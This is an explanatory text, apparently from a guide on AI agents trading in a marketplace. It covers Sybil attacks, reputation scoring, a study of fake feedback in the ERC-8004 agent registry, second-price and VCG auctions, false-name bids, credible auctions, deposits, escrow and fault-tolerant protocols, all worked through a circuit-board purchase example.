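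The buyer's programmer should therefore give the agent no standing access to money. The agent should need a mandate for each order, and ordinary code should show the manager its limits in figures, next to the original request.

### One owner behind many names

Signatures can show that two messages come from the same key, but not that two keys belong to different owners, since anyone can generate a thousand keys in a moment. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the use of many identities by one party and proved how hard it is to prevent. Its model favours the defender, because every message arrives and nobody can forge a signature. Even so, without an authority that vouches for identities, a participant can only test newcomers itself or rely on those it has already accepted to vouch for them.

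To test newcomers directly, the buyer could set each one a task that uses up scarce resources. Douceur's example is a puzzle. The buyer sends a random number y, and the newcomer must find x and z such that a hash function, applied to x, y and z joined together, gives a result ending in n zeros. Finding them takes a number of attempts proportional to 2ⁿ⁻¹, while checking the answer takes one. This has two limits:

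- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities. If the puzzle is easy enough for a small workshop's computer, a rival with 20 times the computing power can pose as 20 sellers.
- The buyer must test everyone at the same moment. Otherwise the attacker solves one puzzle, registers, and uses the same computer for the next name, without limit.

Relying on recommendations has similar problems. Suppose the buyer accepts anyone whom q accepted identities vouch for:

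- Once attackers control q accepted identities, these can vouch for any number of invented ones.
- If the honest participants do not all run their tests at the same time, even the weakest attacker can obtain about |C|/q identities, where |C| is the number of honest participants. With 60 honest participants and three vouchers per newcomer, it can visit them in groups of three and obtain 20.

Douceur concluded that large systems cannot meet the conditions for safety without a central authority, although that authority may be hidden. For example, a system that identifies members by their internet addresses depends on the bodies that allocate those addresses. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that certification works only if the authority gives each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offered no method for ensuring this. Ensuring it usually takes a manual check or a meeting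 in person. For the circuit-board buyer, a company register is a reasonable substitute because founding a company takes time and money, but one person can still own several companies.

### Shedding a bad name

An owner can also escape a bad record by using one name after another, as Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings warned in *Trust in multi-agent systems* (2004). eBay moved users' feedback with them when they changed names, but anyone could register again with a new email address and start with a clean record.

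Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, worked out how much honest participants lose when anyone can easily take a new pseudonym. In their model, members of a large population meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, it earns 2 and its partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

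If names are permanent, a simple rule sustains full cooperation. Everyone cooperates with newcomers and with players who followed the rule in the last round, and cheats those who broke it. A player who cheats gains 1 more than by cooperating, but if it is still there in the next round, it earns −1 instead of 1. Its expected loss is 2(1 − α), where α is the share of players who leave after each round. A cheater gains nothing overall if this loss is at least 1, so the rule works as long as α is no more than one half.

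If names are free, a player can cheat a cooperative partner, rename itself and do the same again, earning 2 every time. In theory, a rule that everybody cheats for ever after a single offence would prevent this, but one mistake or one malicious player would then end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that once a few players are malicious or make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than making all newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment at first. Honest newcomers are then treated badly because of the cheats.

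Both alternatives in the paper make it harder to take a new name. An entry fee lets participants trust newcomers at once, but it shuts out those who expect to earn little. The other is a certificate that each person can obtain only once per market. It need not reveal the person's real name, so it preserves privacy while making a bad record permanent. Somebody still has to check that nobody obtains two certificates, which is the problem Douceur left unsolved.

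### The beta score

Suppose the buyer knows who seller B is and has a list of its past deliveries. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, introduced a widely used way to turn such a list into a number. Let p be the unknown chance that B delivers properly, r the number of good outcomes and s the number of bad ones. Before any deliveries, the buyer treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The probability of a particular sequence with r good and s bad outcomes is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ, so after seeing them the buyer should weight each value of p by that amount. The weights form a beta distribution, and the score is its average:

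score = ∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. Since ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)! for whole numbers a and b, almost everything cancels:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

| Record | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 good, 2 bad | 9/12 | 0.75 |
| 2 good, 8 bad | 3/12 | 0.25 |
| New name, no record | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 2 good, 8 bad, plus 20 invented good reports | 23/32 | 0.72 |
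| New name plus 2 invented good reports | 3/4 | 0.75 |

A seller with two good and eight bad outcomes doubles its score by changing its name. If it also invents two good reports under the new name, its score matches that of a seller with eight real successes in ten deliveries. Under the old name, it would need to invent 24 good reports to reach the same score.

Two changes help. The first is to look at how much evidence lies behind a score. The standard deviation of the beta distribution measures how uncertain p still is. It is about 0.12 for the seller with ten real deliveries and 0.19 for the new name with two reports. The buyer can require a low standard deviation as well as a high score.

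The programmer can also give newcomers a lower starting score. With (r + 1)/(r + s + 6), a new name scores 1/6, or about 0.17, and the seller with two good and eight bad outcomes scores 3/16, or about 0.19, so it gains nothing by renaming itself. As a form of Friedman and Resnick's dues, an honest newcomer must now make 14 good deliveries in a row to reach 0.75, instead of the two needed under the original formula.

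The formula also assumes that the seller's chance of delivering never changes, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. A selfish seller could exploit this assumption by filling 30 small orders honestly to reach a score of 31/32, or 0.97, then taking the payment for a large order and delivering nothing. Its score would fall only to 31/33, or 0.94. Giving recent outcomes more weight makes the score react faster, but the buyer has already lost the payment. The buyer should therefore also record the value of each past order, and treat 30 small orders as weak evidence about a large one.

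### Weighing what witnesses report

Most buyers have no history with most sellers, so they ask others. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, designed a method for using reports from witnesses who may be wrong or dishonest. The buyer first computes a beta score from its own dealings with the seller. It asks other agents for their counts of good and bad outcomes only if it has too little evidence of its own to estimate p, the probability of a good outcome, within a chosen margin.

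TRAVOS judges each witness by the accuracy of its past reports. The buyer looks up earlier occasions when the witness gave a similar report about some seller, counts how that seller then treated the buyer, and uses these outcomes to calculate the probability ρ that such a report is accurate. It then moves the new report's average and standard deviation towards the values that represent no knowledge of the seller, keeping only the fraction ρ of the difference. Suppose a witness reports eight good and two bad outcomes for seller B, and ρ is 0.5. The average moves from 0.75 to 0.625 and the standard deviation from 0.12 to 0.20. A beta distribution with those values corresponds to about 1.9 good and 0.7 bad outcomes, which the buyer adds to its own counts instead of the ten reported.

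This works if witnesses are consistent, if sellers treat all their customers alike, and if the buyer has followed each witness's advice often enough to judge it. A Sybil attack undermines the last condition, since new witnesses have no record. If the buyer divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal ranges to decide which reports are similar, an unknown witness starts with a ρ of one fifth. A report of 20 good outcomes then counts as only about 0.9 good and 0.3 bad. But a hundred new names that all send this report add about 90 good and 31 bad outcomes, which raises the score of a seller with two good and eight bad outcomes from 0.25 to about 0.70. The programmer therefore needs to cap the total weight of unknown witnesses.

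FIRE, which Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt published in 2006, draws on four kinds of evidence: the buyer's own experience, rules about roles (such as trusting agents with the same owner), reports from witnesses, and references that the seller collects from past customers and shows to the buyer. It gives recent ratings more weight, and combines the four results by weighting each according to how reliable it appears and how much the programmer values that kind of evidence.

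The references help a newcomer's first customers because nobody has to search for witnesses. A past customer's signature prevents the seller from altering a reference, but the seller chooses which ones to show, so the buyer should assume they represent the best part of the seller's record. The original form of FIRE assumes that agents share their experiences willingly and honestly. That is a poor assumption in the circuit-board market, where seller A would be the best-informed witness about seller B but has a strong incentive to disparage it.

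### A public reputation system in use

ERC-8004 is a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. One registry gives every agent an identity with a link to a file that describes it. A second holds feedback about agents, which any account except the agent's own registered owner or operators can submit. An identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a new owner can take over an agent's good record. A third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, was not yet operating at the time of the first study of the standard across several blockchains, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026).

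Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in the identity and feedback registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from the start of each until 13 May 2026. They downloaded the files linked from the entries, converted the fee for each entry into dollars, and collected records of payments made with x402, a protocol for web payments in digital currency.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
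| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one report | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

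Few of the registered agents appear to be working programs. On Ethereum, 53% have no description file, and bulk registrations created almost half of the identities. Even the 3% to 15% in the table may overstate the share of live agents, because it counts listed services whether or not they respond.

To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account, and flagged reviewers whose funding traced back to the same source. A shared source suggests a common owner but doesn't prove it. Unrelated customers of an exchange could also share a source if the exchange pays out from an ordinary account, and a careful attacker could fund every account separately. However, the flagged groups' behaviour does look automated. The largest groups moved through long lists of agents, giving the same scores with the same labels. On Base, one reviewer rated the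 same agent 1,181 times.

Removing the flagged records left most rated agents on BSC and Base with no feedback from which to calculate a score. Among agents that still had some feedback, the median agent's score fell by 11 points on Ethereum and rose by 9.1 on BSC.

The study also examined whether the average of an agent's feedback could mean anything in the first place, and found four faults:

- **Mixed scales.** The same field holds ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Even under the single label "review", some people rated out of 5 and others out of 100.
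- **No limit on influence.** An attacker who wants to move an average from m to τ, when n ratings already exist, needs just one rating of (n + 1)τ − nm. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring it to zero. If the registry capped ratings at 100, lifting an agent to 90 would take n(90 − m)/10 top ratings, rounded up. For the median agent on each blockchain, that is one.
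- **No evidence of a deal.** Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback includes neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent a payment of the type that x402 uses.
- **Low cost.** On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments that the researchers could trace to it, about 259 times the price of a false report.

The standard's specification does warn against averaging all feedback. Its summary function requires the caller to list the reviewers whose feedback should count, and the job of rating reviewers is left to other services. Those services do not yet exist in the intended form, so the buyer's programmer has to produce the list.

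Xiong and colleagues propose six repairs:

| Problem | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Registered agents that do not work | One standard test of whether an agent is live; directories hide those that fail |
| Mixed scales | A register that gives each label a unit, a range and a direction, with one standard label for an overall rating |
| No limit on influence | A median or trimmed average, ratings kept within range, a cap per reviewer, and more weight for distinct reviewers with evidence |
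| No evidence of a deal | Feedback must refer to a payment or a confirmed task, or at least carry a mark that shows whether it does |
| Low cost | A deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute, or weight in proportion to the amount paid |
| Many accounts with one owner | A standard filter that groups reviewers by source of funds or verified identity, caps each group, and bars an owner's whole group from rating its agent |

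They have not built or tested these repairs, which depend on one another. An attacker needs about half of all ratings to control a median, but flagged reviewers wrote more than 90% of the feedback on BSC and Base, so a median would not help there without the filter. Proof of payment does not show that a customer received any boards, because a seller can pay itself from another account and lose only the fees.

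### A first deal with a stranger

Suppose an agent calling itself seller D offers the buyer 500 boards for 84. The buyer has never dealt with it. Its agent can proceed as follows:

1. **Check the key.** Verify the signature on the offer and the certificate for the seller's domain, and store the key. Refuse if either check fails. If a known seller turns up with a new key, refuse unless the old key has signed the new one or the owner confirms the change by another route.
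2. **Check the authority.** Ask for a document, signed by the owner's company, that lets this agent sell these goods at this price, and check its expiry date. Look the company up in a public register and contact it through the details there, because the seller can put anything in its own message. Refuse if no company accepts responsibility for the order.
3. **Look for an old name.** Compare the company, its directors, its bank account and its delivery address with those of sellers that have let the buyer down. A match with seller C is a reason to refuse.
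4. **Weigh the record.** Start from the low score for newcomers, 1/6. Add reports only from witnesses the buyer already knows or can tell apart by more than their keys, and ignore praise from unknown accounts, however much of it there is.
5. **Limit the loss.** Calculate the most the buyer can afford to pay in advance, and put that figure in the payment mandate so that the agent cannot exceed it.

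For the last step, let p be the score and x the advance payment. The boards are worth 120 to the buyer, so it gains 36 if D delivers and loses x if D does not. The buyer gains on average if 36p > x(1 − p), that is, if x < 36p/(1 − p).

| Score | Largest advance payment |
|---|---|
| 1/6 (newcomer) | 7.2 |
| 0.25 | 12 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.75 | 108, so the buyer may pay the full 84 |

If a failed delivery would also stop the production line, at a cost of 10, the buyer must subtract 10 from each figure. The newcomer's limit then falls below zero, and the buyer should not order from D even if D asks for nothing in advance. The buyer could still place a trial order for 50 boards that it doesn't urgently need, and pay on delivery. Four good deliveries in a row would raise D's score to 5/10 and its limit to 26, with the production risk included.

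The calculation treats p as fixed, although a larger advance gives D more reason to disappear with it. The buyer should raise the advance in small steps, as partners do in the models of long-term relationships that Friedman and Resnick cite. It should also keep the advance below what D could expect to earn from later orders. If D insists on the full 84 at once, the buyer should turn to seller B. After each delivery, the agent should record the outcome under D's company as well as D's key, so that the record survives a change of name.

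## Setting prices, deposits and penalties so that honesty pays

A cap on advance payments limits what the buyer can lose to a dishonest seller, but it doesn't give the seller a reason to be honest. Other rules about money can. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' bids or reports into an outcome and payments. Economists try to design mechanisms in which self-interested participants do best by telling the truth.

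Whoever runs the marketplace chooses the rules, which may be an outside operator or a buyer that sends out its own call for proposals. An agent's programmer often has no say in the rules but still needs to know what they reward, because a bid that is right under one rule can lose money under another.

### Why sellers overstate their costs

Sellers A, B and C can make the batch of boards for 70, 80 and 95. When the winner receives its own bid, a seller earns nothing by bidding its cost, and the best margin to add depends on what it expects from its rivals. Suppose A thinks their lowest bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 70 and 106. A bid of b then wins with probability (106 − b)/36, and A's expected profit is:

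(b − 70)(106 − b)/36

A's expected profit is largest at a bid of 88, halfway between 70 and 106, where it equals 9. If B bids 84, A loses the order despite its lower cost.

### Paying the second-lowest bid

In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proposed a rule that removes the guesswork from bidding. In its version for buying, the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest bid. If the sellers bid 70, 80 and 95, seller A wins with the bid of 70 and receives 80. A earns 10 and the buyer gains 40, for the same total of 50 as in the closed system.

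To see why a seller should bid its true cost c, let m be the lowest bid among its rivals.

- **If m is above c,** an honest bid wins and earns m − c. Any other bid below m earns exactly the same, because m sets the price. A bid above m loses the order and the profit.
- **If m is below c,** an honest bid loses and earns nothing. Any other bid above m also loses. A bid below m wins, but the seller receives only m and loses c − m on the job.
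- **If m equals c,** the seller earns nothing whether it wins or loses.

No other bid does better than c, whatever the rivals do and even if they are irrational, so bidding c is called a dominant strategy. Seller A doesn't need to predict what B and C will do, so its programmer can write the bidding code in one line.

A is paid 80, although it would have accepted 70, because it reveals the 70 only if its bid does not affect what it receives. Ausubel and Milgrom generalize this point in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*. Under standard assumptions, any other auction that always picks the best bidder and neither charges nor pays the losers produces the same average payments.

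The rule needs a ceiling price in case only one seller replies. If the buyer announces its true limit of 120 and B and C stay silent, A receives 120 and the buyer gains nothing. The proof also assumes that the winner delivers at the price the auction sets. But seller C could bid 65, win at a price of 70, and then demand 110 just before the delivery date.

### The invented bid of 71

If the buyer runs the auction itself, it sees all the bids, so it can tell seller A that the next bid was 71 and pay 71 instead of 80. Seller A cannot detect this, because a real rival might well have bid 71. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call this a safe deviation, meaning that everything each bidder observes has an innocent explanation. They quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the second-highest bid was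 much lower.

A seller that expects this treatment will assume it will receive little more than its own bid, so it will go back to bidding 88. An honest buyer also suffers if sellers suspect it of doing this. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) points out that suspicious bidders may not take part at all.

Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't profit by breaking the rules in a way no bidder could detect. They proved that no revenue-maximizing auction in which only the winner pays can be credible, truthful and finished in a single round of bids. Each of the standard formats has two of these properties. A first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, is credible and takes one round, but it isn't truthful. *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments* (2020) notes that large advertising exchanges switched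 from second-price to first-price auctions because their customers wanted transparency.

The truthful and credible format is a clock auction. For buying, the price starts at a ceiling and falls as sellers drop out, until only one remains. That seller gets the order at the price where its last rival left. B leaves at 80, so A receives 80. The buyer could pretend that B is still bidding and let the price fall further, but it would risk losing A. Suppose the buyer considers all costs between 50 and 110 equally likely. When only A is left at 80, the buyer can stop and gain 40 for certain. If it lowers the price to 79, A stays with probability 29/30, so the expected gain is 41 × 29/30, or about 39.6. In the sealed auction, the invented bid carried no such risk because the buyer had already read A's bid of 70.

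This protection depends on the price at which the clock starts. With those beliefs, (120 − x)(x − 50) is largest at x = 85, so a buyer with one seller left at a price above 85 would profit by inventing rivals. A buyer that starts the clock at 85 has no reason to cheat, but it turns away every seller whose cost is between 85 and 120.

Cryptography offers another remedy, but it requires a second round. *Credible, Strategyproof, Optimal, and Bounded Expected-Round Single-Item Auctions for all Distributions* (2022) describes a design by Ferreira and Weinberg in which each bidder first sends a deposit and a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the bid without revealing it. Bidders reveal their bids only after all the commitments are in, so the buyer must commit to any fake bids before it sees the real ones. It could still commit to fakes at 71, 72, 73 and so on and reveal only the most useful,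 so a bidder that fails to reveal its bid must lose its deposit.

The sellers all need to see the same envelopes. If all messages pass through the buyer, the buyer can show different envelopes to different sellers. *Credible, Optimal Auctions via Public Broadcast* (2023) therefore gives bidders a channel on which each message reaches everyone.

### Several goods and several names

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price rule to goods whose values depend on each other. Suppose a circuit-board factory auctions two production slots to buyers' agents. Each agent reports what every combination of slots is worth to it. The mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

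payment = (best total value for the others without this bidder) − (the others' total value in the chosen allocation)

The bidder's gain is its true value for what it gets, plus the others' reported value, minus the first term, which does not depend on the bidder's own report. The mechanism maximises the bidder's *reported* value plus the others' reported value. If the bidder reports truthfully, the mechanism therefore maximises the bidder's gain, so lying cannot increase it.

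The proof assumes that each bidder uses one name. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002) showed in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* what happens when a bidder uses several, which is a form of Sybil attack. Suppose bidder 1 values each slot at 6 and both at 12. Bidder 2 values the pair at 8 and a single slot at nothing, because it has one large order that needs both.

If bidder 1 is truthful, it wins both slots. Without it, bidder 2 would have got a value of 8, so bidder 1 pays 8. Now suppose bidder 1 registers under two names, each of which bids 6 for a different slot. Both names win. Without the first name, the best allocation for the others is still to give bidder 2 the pair, worth 8. With it, the second name gets a slot worth 6. The first name therefore pays 8 − 6 = 2, and so does the second. Exaggeration makes the trick even more profitable:

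| Bidder 1's bids | Payment | Bidder 1's gain |
|---|---|---|
| One name: 6 for either slot, 12 for both | 8 | 4 |
| Two names: 6 for one slot each | 2 + 2 = 4 | 8 |
| Two names: 8 for one slot each | 0 + 0 = 0 | 12 |

The last version would work even for a bidder that values each slot at only 1. That bidder would pay nothing and take both slots from a rival that values them at 8.

Yokoo and colleagues also proved that no auction for combinations of goods can always choose the most valuable allocation and make honest bidding under one name a dominant strategy. The numbers above are enough to follow the argument:

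1. Suppose such an auction exists, and two separate bidders each want one slot, a different one, at 6, while bidder 2 wants the pair at 8. The two single bidders must win. Either of them would still win if its value were just over 2, and would then pay no more than that. It must therefore pay no more than that when its value is 6, or it would profit by understating.
2. A single owner that values each slot at 6 must pay no more than about 4 for both. Otherwise it would split into two names.
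3. An owner that values each slot at 3 should lose, because 6 is less than 8. But if it claims to value them at 6 each, it wins both for about 4 and gains 2. Honesty is therefore not its best strategy, which contradicts the assumption.

When a marketplace cannot reliably identify its participants, protecting it against false-name bids can greatly reduce the total value of its allocations. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000) presents a protocol that withstands such bids but does not guarantee the best allocation. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, any such protocol for m goods achieves at most 2/(m + 1) of the best total value in the worst case, or about 18% for ten goods.

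Yokoo and colleagues showed that bidders can't gain from false names in VCG if the goods are substitutes for all bidders, as when the goods are identical and each extra unit is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. False names don't help in the auction for one batch of boards either. If seller A enters a second bid of 119, the price is still B's 80, and if A enters one below 80, it lowers the price it receives.

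### Collusion, computation and bargaining

Two sellers can defeat the second-price rule by agreeing in advance that one of them will stay out. If B stays out, the price rises from 80 to C's bid of 95, and A can share the extra 15 with B. The rule also makes the agreement easier to keep, because B would still lose to A's 70 if it broke its word and bid 80. If the winner were instead paid its own bid, A would have to bid about 94 to profit from the agreement, and B could break it and win by bidding 93.

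VCG can also earn the seller nothing when some bidders want only a package. Ausubel and Milgrom describe an auction of two spectrum licences with three bidders. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair, and the other two would each pay $2 billion for a single licence. The two single-licence bidders win and pay nothing, because without either of them, the most value the others could get would still be $2 billion. If one of them had not taken part, the government would have earned $2 billion. Ausubel and Milgrom consider this loss of revenue decisive against VCG for most practical purposes. It cannot happen if the licences are substitutes for every bidder.

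Computation is another limit. With 20 goods there are more than a million packages to value, and finding the best allocation can be very hard. A programmer might use a quick method that finds a fairly good allocation, but the proof of truthfulness relies on the mechanism finding the best one, and a bidder may profit from a lie that steers the quick method in its favor. Bidders may also have to compute their own values. For example, a factory that must plan its production to find its cost has to decide how much computing time to spend on planning. *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) lists computational limits, along with collusion and lying auctioneers, in a guide to when the Vickrey auction is suitable.

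Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied bargaining between one buyer and one seller. They assumed that each side knows only its own value for the goods, and that the two sides' possible values overlap. They proved that no mechanism can simultaneously make honesty an equilibrium, ensure that neither side expects a loss, work without an outside subsidy, and produce a trade whenever the goods are worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

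They worked out the case where the boards' value to the buyer and cost to the seller are each equally likely to be anything within the same range. If that range is 60 to 120, the best possible mechanism trades only if the value exceeds the cost by at least 15, and securing every worthwhile trade would take a subsidy of 10 per negotiation. One such mechanism has both sides name a price at the same time and trades at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. A seller with a cost of 80 would name about 88 and a buyer with a value of 90 would name 85, so they don't trade, although both could have gained. Over all cases, the mechanism still achieves 27/32, or 84%, of the possible gains.

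A failed deal is therefore not always a bug in the negotiating agent. Competition reduces the problem, and *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many proofs that trade approaches full efficiency as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. A fixed price also works if the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest possible cost. If everyone knows that the boards are worth at least 100 to the buyer and cost the seller at most 95, both can accept a price of 97.

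### Bidding under somebody else's rules

A programmer who has to accept the rules should first examine how the agent's own bid affects the price and who could tamper with that price.

| Rules | What a seller's agent should do |
|---|---|
| The winner receives its own bid | Bid above cost, using an estimate of rivals' bids |
| The winner receives the second-lowest bid, and sellers can verify the bids | Bid the true cost |
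| The winner receives the second-lowest bid, but only the buyer sees the bids | Bid above cost if the buyer might invent a bid |
| Falling clock | Stay until the price reaches the true cost |
| VCG for several goods | Report true costs, and expect that rivals may use several names |

The seller's true cost includes everything it expects to lose if it wins, such as penalties for late delivery. A buyer's agent that can't change the marketplace's rules can still choose its ceiling price, decline to take part and, if the rules allow extra terms, ask for a deposit in its call for proposals.

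The programmer should also have ordinary code calculate the bid, because language models do not reliably find a dominant strategy. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four models bid for an item worth between $0 and $49 to them in a second-price auction. They deliberately chose older models that still make mistakes; more capable models were already close to truthful. All four bid too little on average, by between $0.50 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and $5.30 (Gemma 3 27B). A clock auction reduced Gemma's average error to $0.30. Setting out the possible outcomes in the prompt roughly halved the errors, but asking models to form beliefs about their opponents made them bid worse overall.

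In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), llama-4-scout bid its true value of 90 in all 30 trials, but llama-3.1-8b did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Both always produced the efficient outcome. In an early run, llama-4-scout looked less truthful than it was because the software took the first number in its answer as the bid instead of the last. In a real market, that bug would have committed the agent's owner to the wrong price.

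### When a deposit deters

Truthful bids do not guarantee delivery. Suppose the buyer pays seller B 84 in advance for tested boards, which cost B 80 to make. By skipping the tests and using cheap materials, B could make a batch for 50 and keep an extra 30. Call this gain g. Let p be the probability that somebody detects the cheat and proves it to whoever holds B's deposit. B then loses the deposit D and the profit F that it would have made from future trade. Compared with honest work, cheating changes B's expected profit by:

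g − p(D + F)

Cheating does not pay if p(D + F) > g, where p is the probability of being caught, D is the deposit, F is the value of the trade a caught cheater loses, and g is the gain from cheating. If g = 30 and p = 0.6, D + F must exceed 30/0.6 = 50.

The value of future trade depends on how long the relationship is likely to last. If B earns 4 on each honest order and there is always an 80% chance of another, F is 4 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 16, and the deposit must exceed 34. If B can return under a new name, F may be close to zero and the deposit must exceed 50. If the chance of detection falls to 0.3, D + F must exceed 100, which is more than the price of the boards. Better inspections can therefore let a marketplace require much smaller deposits from its sellers.

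Inspections are also sometimes wrong. If an honest seller is wrongly penalised with probability q, cheating raises its chance of losing D + F by only p − q, so the condition becomes (p − q)(D + F) > g. With q = 0.05, D + F must exceed about 54.5. At that minimum, an honest seller expects to lose about 2.7 per order and will add this to its bid.

The designer must decide who receives a forfeited deposit. If it goes to the marketplace, seller C's trick of bidding 65 and then demanding 110 can still work, because C can offer to deliver for 110 provided the buyer reports no breach. The buyer gains 10 by agreeing and nothing by refusing. If a deposit of D goes to the buyer instead, refusing earns the buyer D, so it will pay no more than 120 − D. C needs more than 95 to make a profit, so a deposit of 25 or more makes the trick unprofitable. But a buyer that receives the deposit also has a reason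 to make false complaints, so the holder of the deposit should require evidence from someone else, such as the carrier or a testing laboratory.

### Escrow and withdrawal fees

An escrow service holds the buyer's payment until the agreed evidence of delivery arrives, and returns it if the seller ships nothing. If the service also waits for an inspection, the price acts as a deposit. If seller B then sends bad boards, it has a 60% chance of losing the 84 payment. Its expected loss of 50.4 is more than the 30 it would save, so no separate deposit is needed.

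Escrow leaves the seller exposed instead. Boards made to the buyer's design may be worthless to anyone else, so the buyer could reject a good batch and offer to take it at half price. An independent inspection or a deposit from the buyer protects the seller. The escrow service can also cheat. If it holds 84 for each of 200 orders, it could disappear with 16,800, so the deterrence condition applies to it too, with g equal to 16,800.

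Sometimes both parties are better off if one can withdraw from a contract. A seller's machine may break down, or the buyer may find a much cheaper supplier. A contract can't list every such event, and a party might lie about events that only it can observe. *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) proposed letting either party withdraw at any time, for any reason, by paying the other a fee set in advance.

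In their example, a buyer's best alternative price will turn out to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a seller's anywhere from 0 to 110, with all values equally likely. The buyer expects to pay 50 elsewhere and the seller expects to receive 55, so no binding price suits both. If they instead agree on 52.5, with withdrawal fees of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller, and the seller has to decide first, the buyer's expected cost falls to about 45.8 and the seller's expected income rises to about 61.7. Both gain because each can take a very good alternative if one appears.

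The parties do not always leave when they should. A seller who ignored the buyer's plans would withdraw for any alternative above 72.5, the price plus its fee. But there is a 22.5% chance that the buyer will find a price below 22.5 and withdraw, in which case the seller leaves free of charge and collects 30. The seller therefore holds out unless its alternative exceeds:

52.5 + (20 + 0.225 × 30)/0.775 ≈ 87

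Sandholm and Lesser proved that the best contract that lets parties withdraw for a fee is never worse than the best binding one, as long as the value of their alternatives is bounded. This is because a high enough fee makes a contract binding in practice.

It is better for the parties to decide in turn, because the last one then faces a simple choice. If they must decide at the same time and have no trusted third party, they can exchange encrypted decisions and reveal the keys afterwards. Fees that rise over time stop agents from endlessly leaving and rejoining contracts.

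Rising withdrawal fees also match the harm to the circuit-board buyer, who can still order from another seller after a withdrawal on the first day but not after one just before delivery. A late fee below 25 would make seller C's trick profitable again. The seller should pay the highest fee it could owe into escrow at the start, because the buyer cannot collect from an agent that has disappeared.

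### Faulty and malicious participants

All these calculations assume that participants are rational, that the designer knows roughly what they stand to gain, and that nobody pays them on the side. If a rival secretly offers seller B 40 to send bad boards, B's gain from cheating rises from 30 to 70, and D + F must exceed about 117 instead of 50. If the rival owns the seller and would gain 200 from stopping the buyer's production line, D + F must exceed about 333, but the designer has no way of knowing this.

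A deposit cannot prevent a crash, but it can compensate the buyer afterwards and may persuade the owner to buy more reliable equipment beforehand.

Engineers traditionally handle arbitrary failures by copying a service onto many machines and requiring enough of them to agree. This works only if most of the machines follow the protocol, which is doubtful if each has a different owner who would profit by deviating. The BAR model of Aiyer and colleagues combines this approach with incentives. It allows a limited number of Byzantine machines, which may do anything, and any number of rational ones, which deviate when it benefits their owners. The designer must prove either that following the protocol exactly is best for those owners, or that the service works despite all such deviations.

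To test the model, Aiyer and colleagues built a service in which members back up each other's files. Several of its techniques address selfish behaviour that ordinary fault tolerance ignores:

- **Withholding cooperation.** A member that expects a message from another sends it nothing more until the message arrives. A member that saves effort by staying silent risks losing access to the service.
- **Balanced costs.** Sometimes a member may truthfully report that a proposal never arrived, or lie to avoid sending a copy of it. The designers made the report at least as long as the proposal, so the lie saves no bandwidth.
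- **Penance.** Members whose timeout messages come too early or too late must send extra messages to the others.
- **Proof of misbehaviour.** If a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages together prove its fault.

The backup service also has a way to prove that a member failed to answer in time. Members send requests to each other through the group, which acts as a witness. The group records each request, passes it on, and issues a signed statement if no answer arrives in time. The circuit-board market could use the same method for delivery notices and complaints if both parties belonged to the group.

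The guarantees hold if at most (n − 2)/3 of the n members are Byzantine. Eleven companies could run an auction and its escrow records together, even if three of them were broken or malicious. Ordinary protocols of this kind need only ten. This protocol needs one more because it excludes the member whose proposal is under discussion from the final steps, as that member may want to delay the decision.

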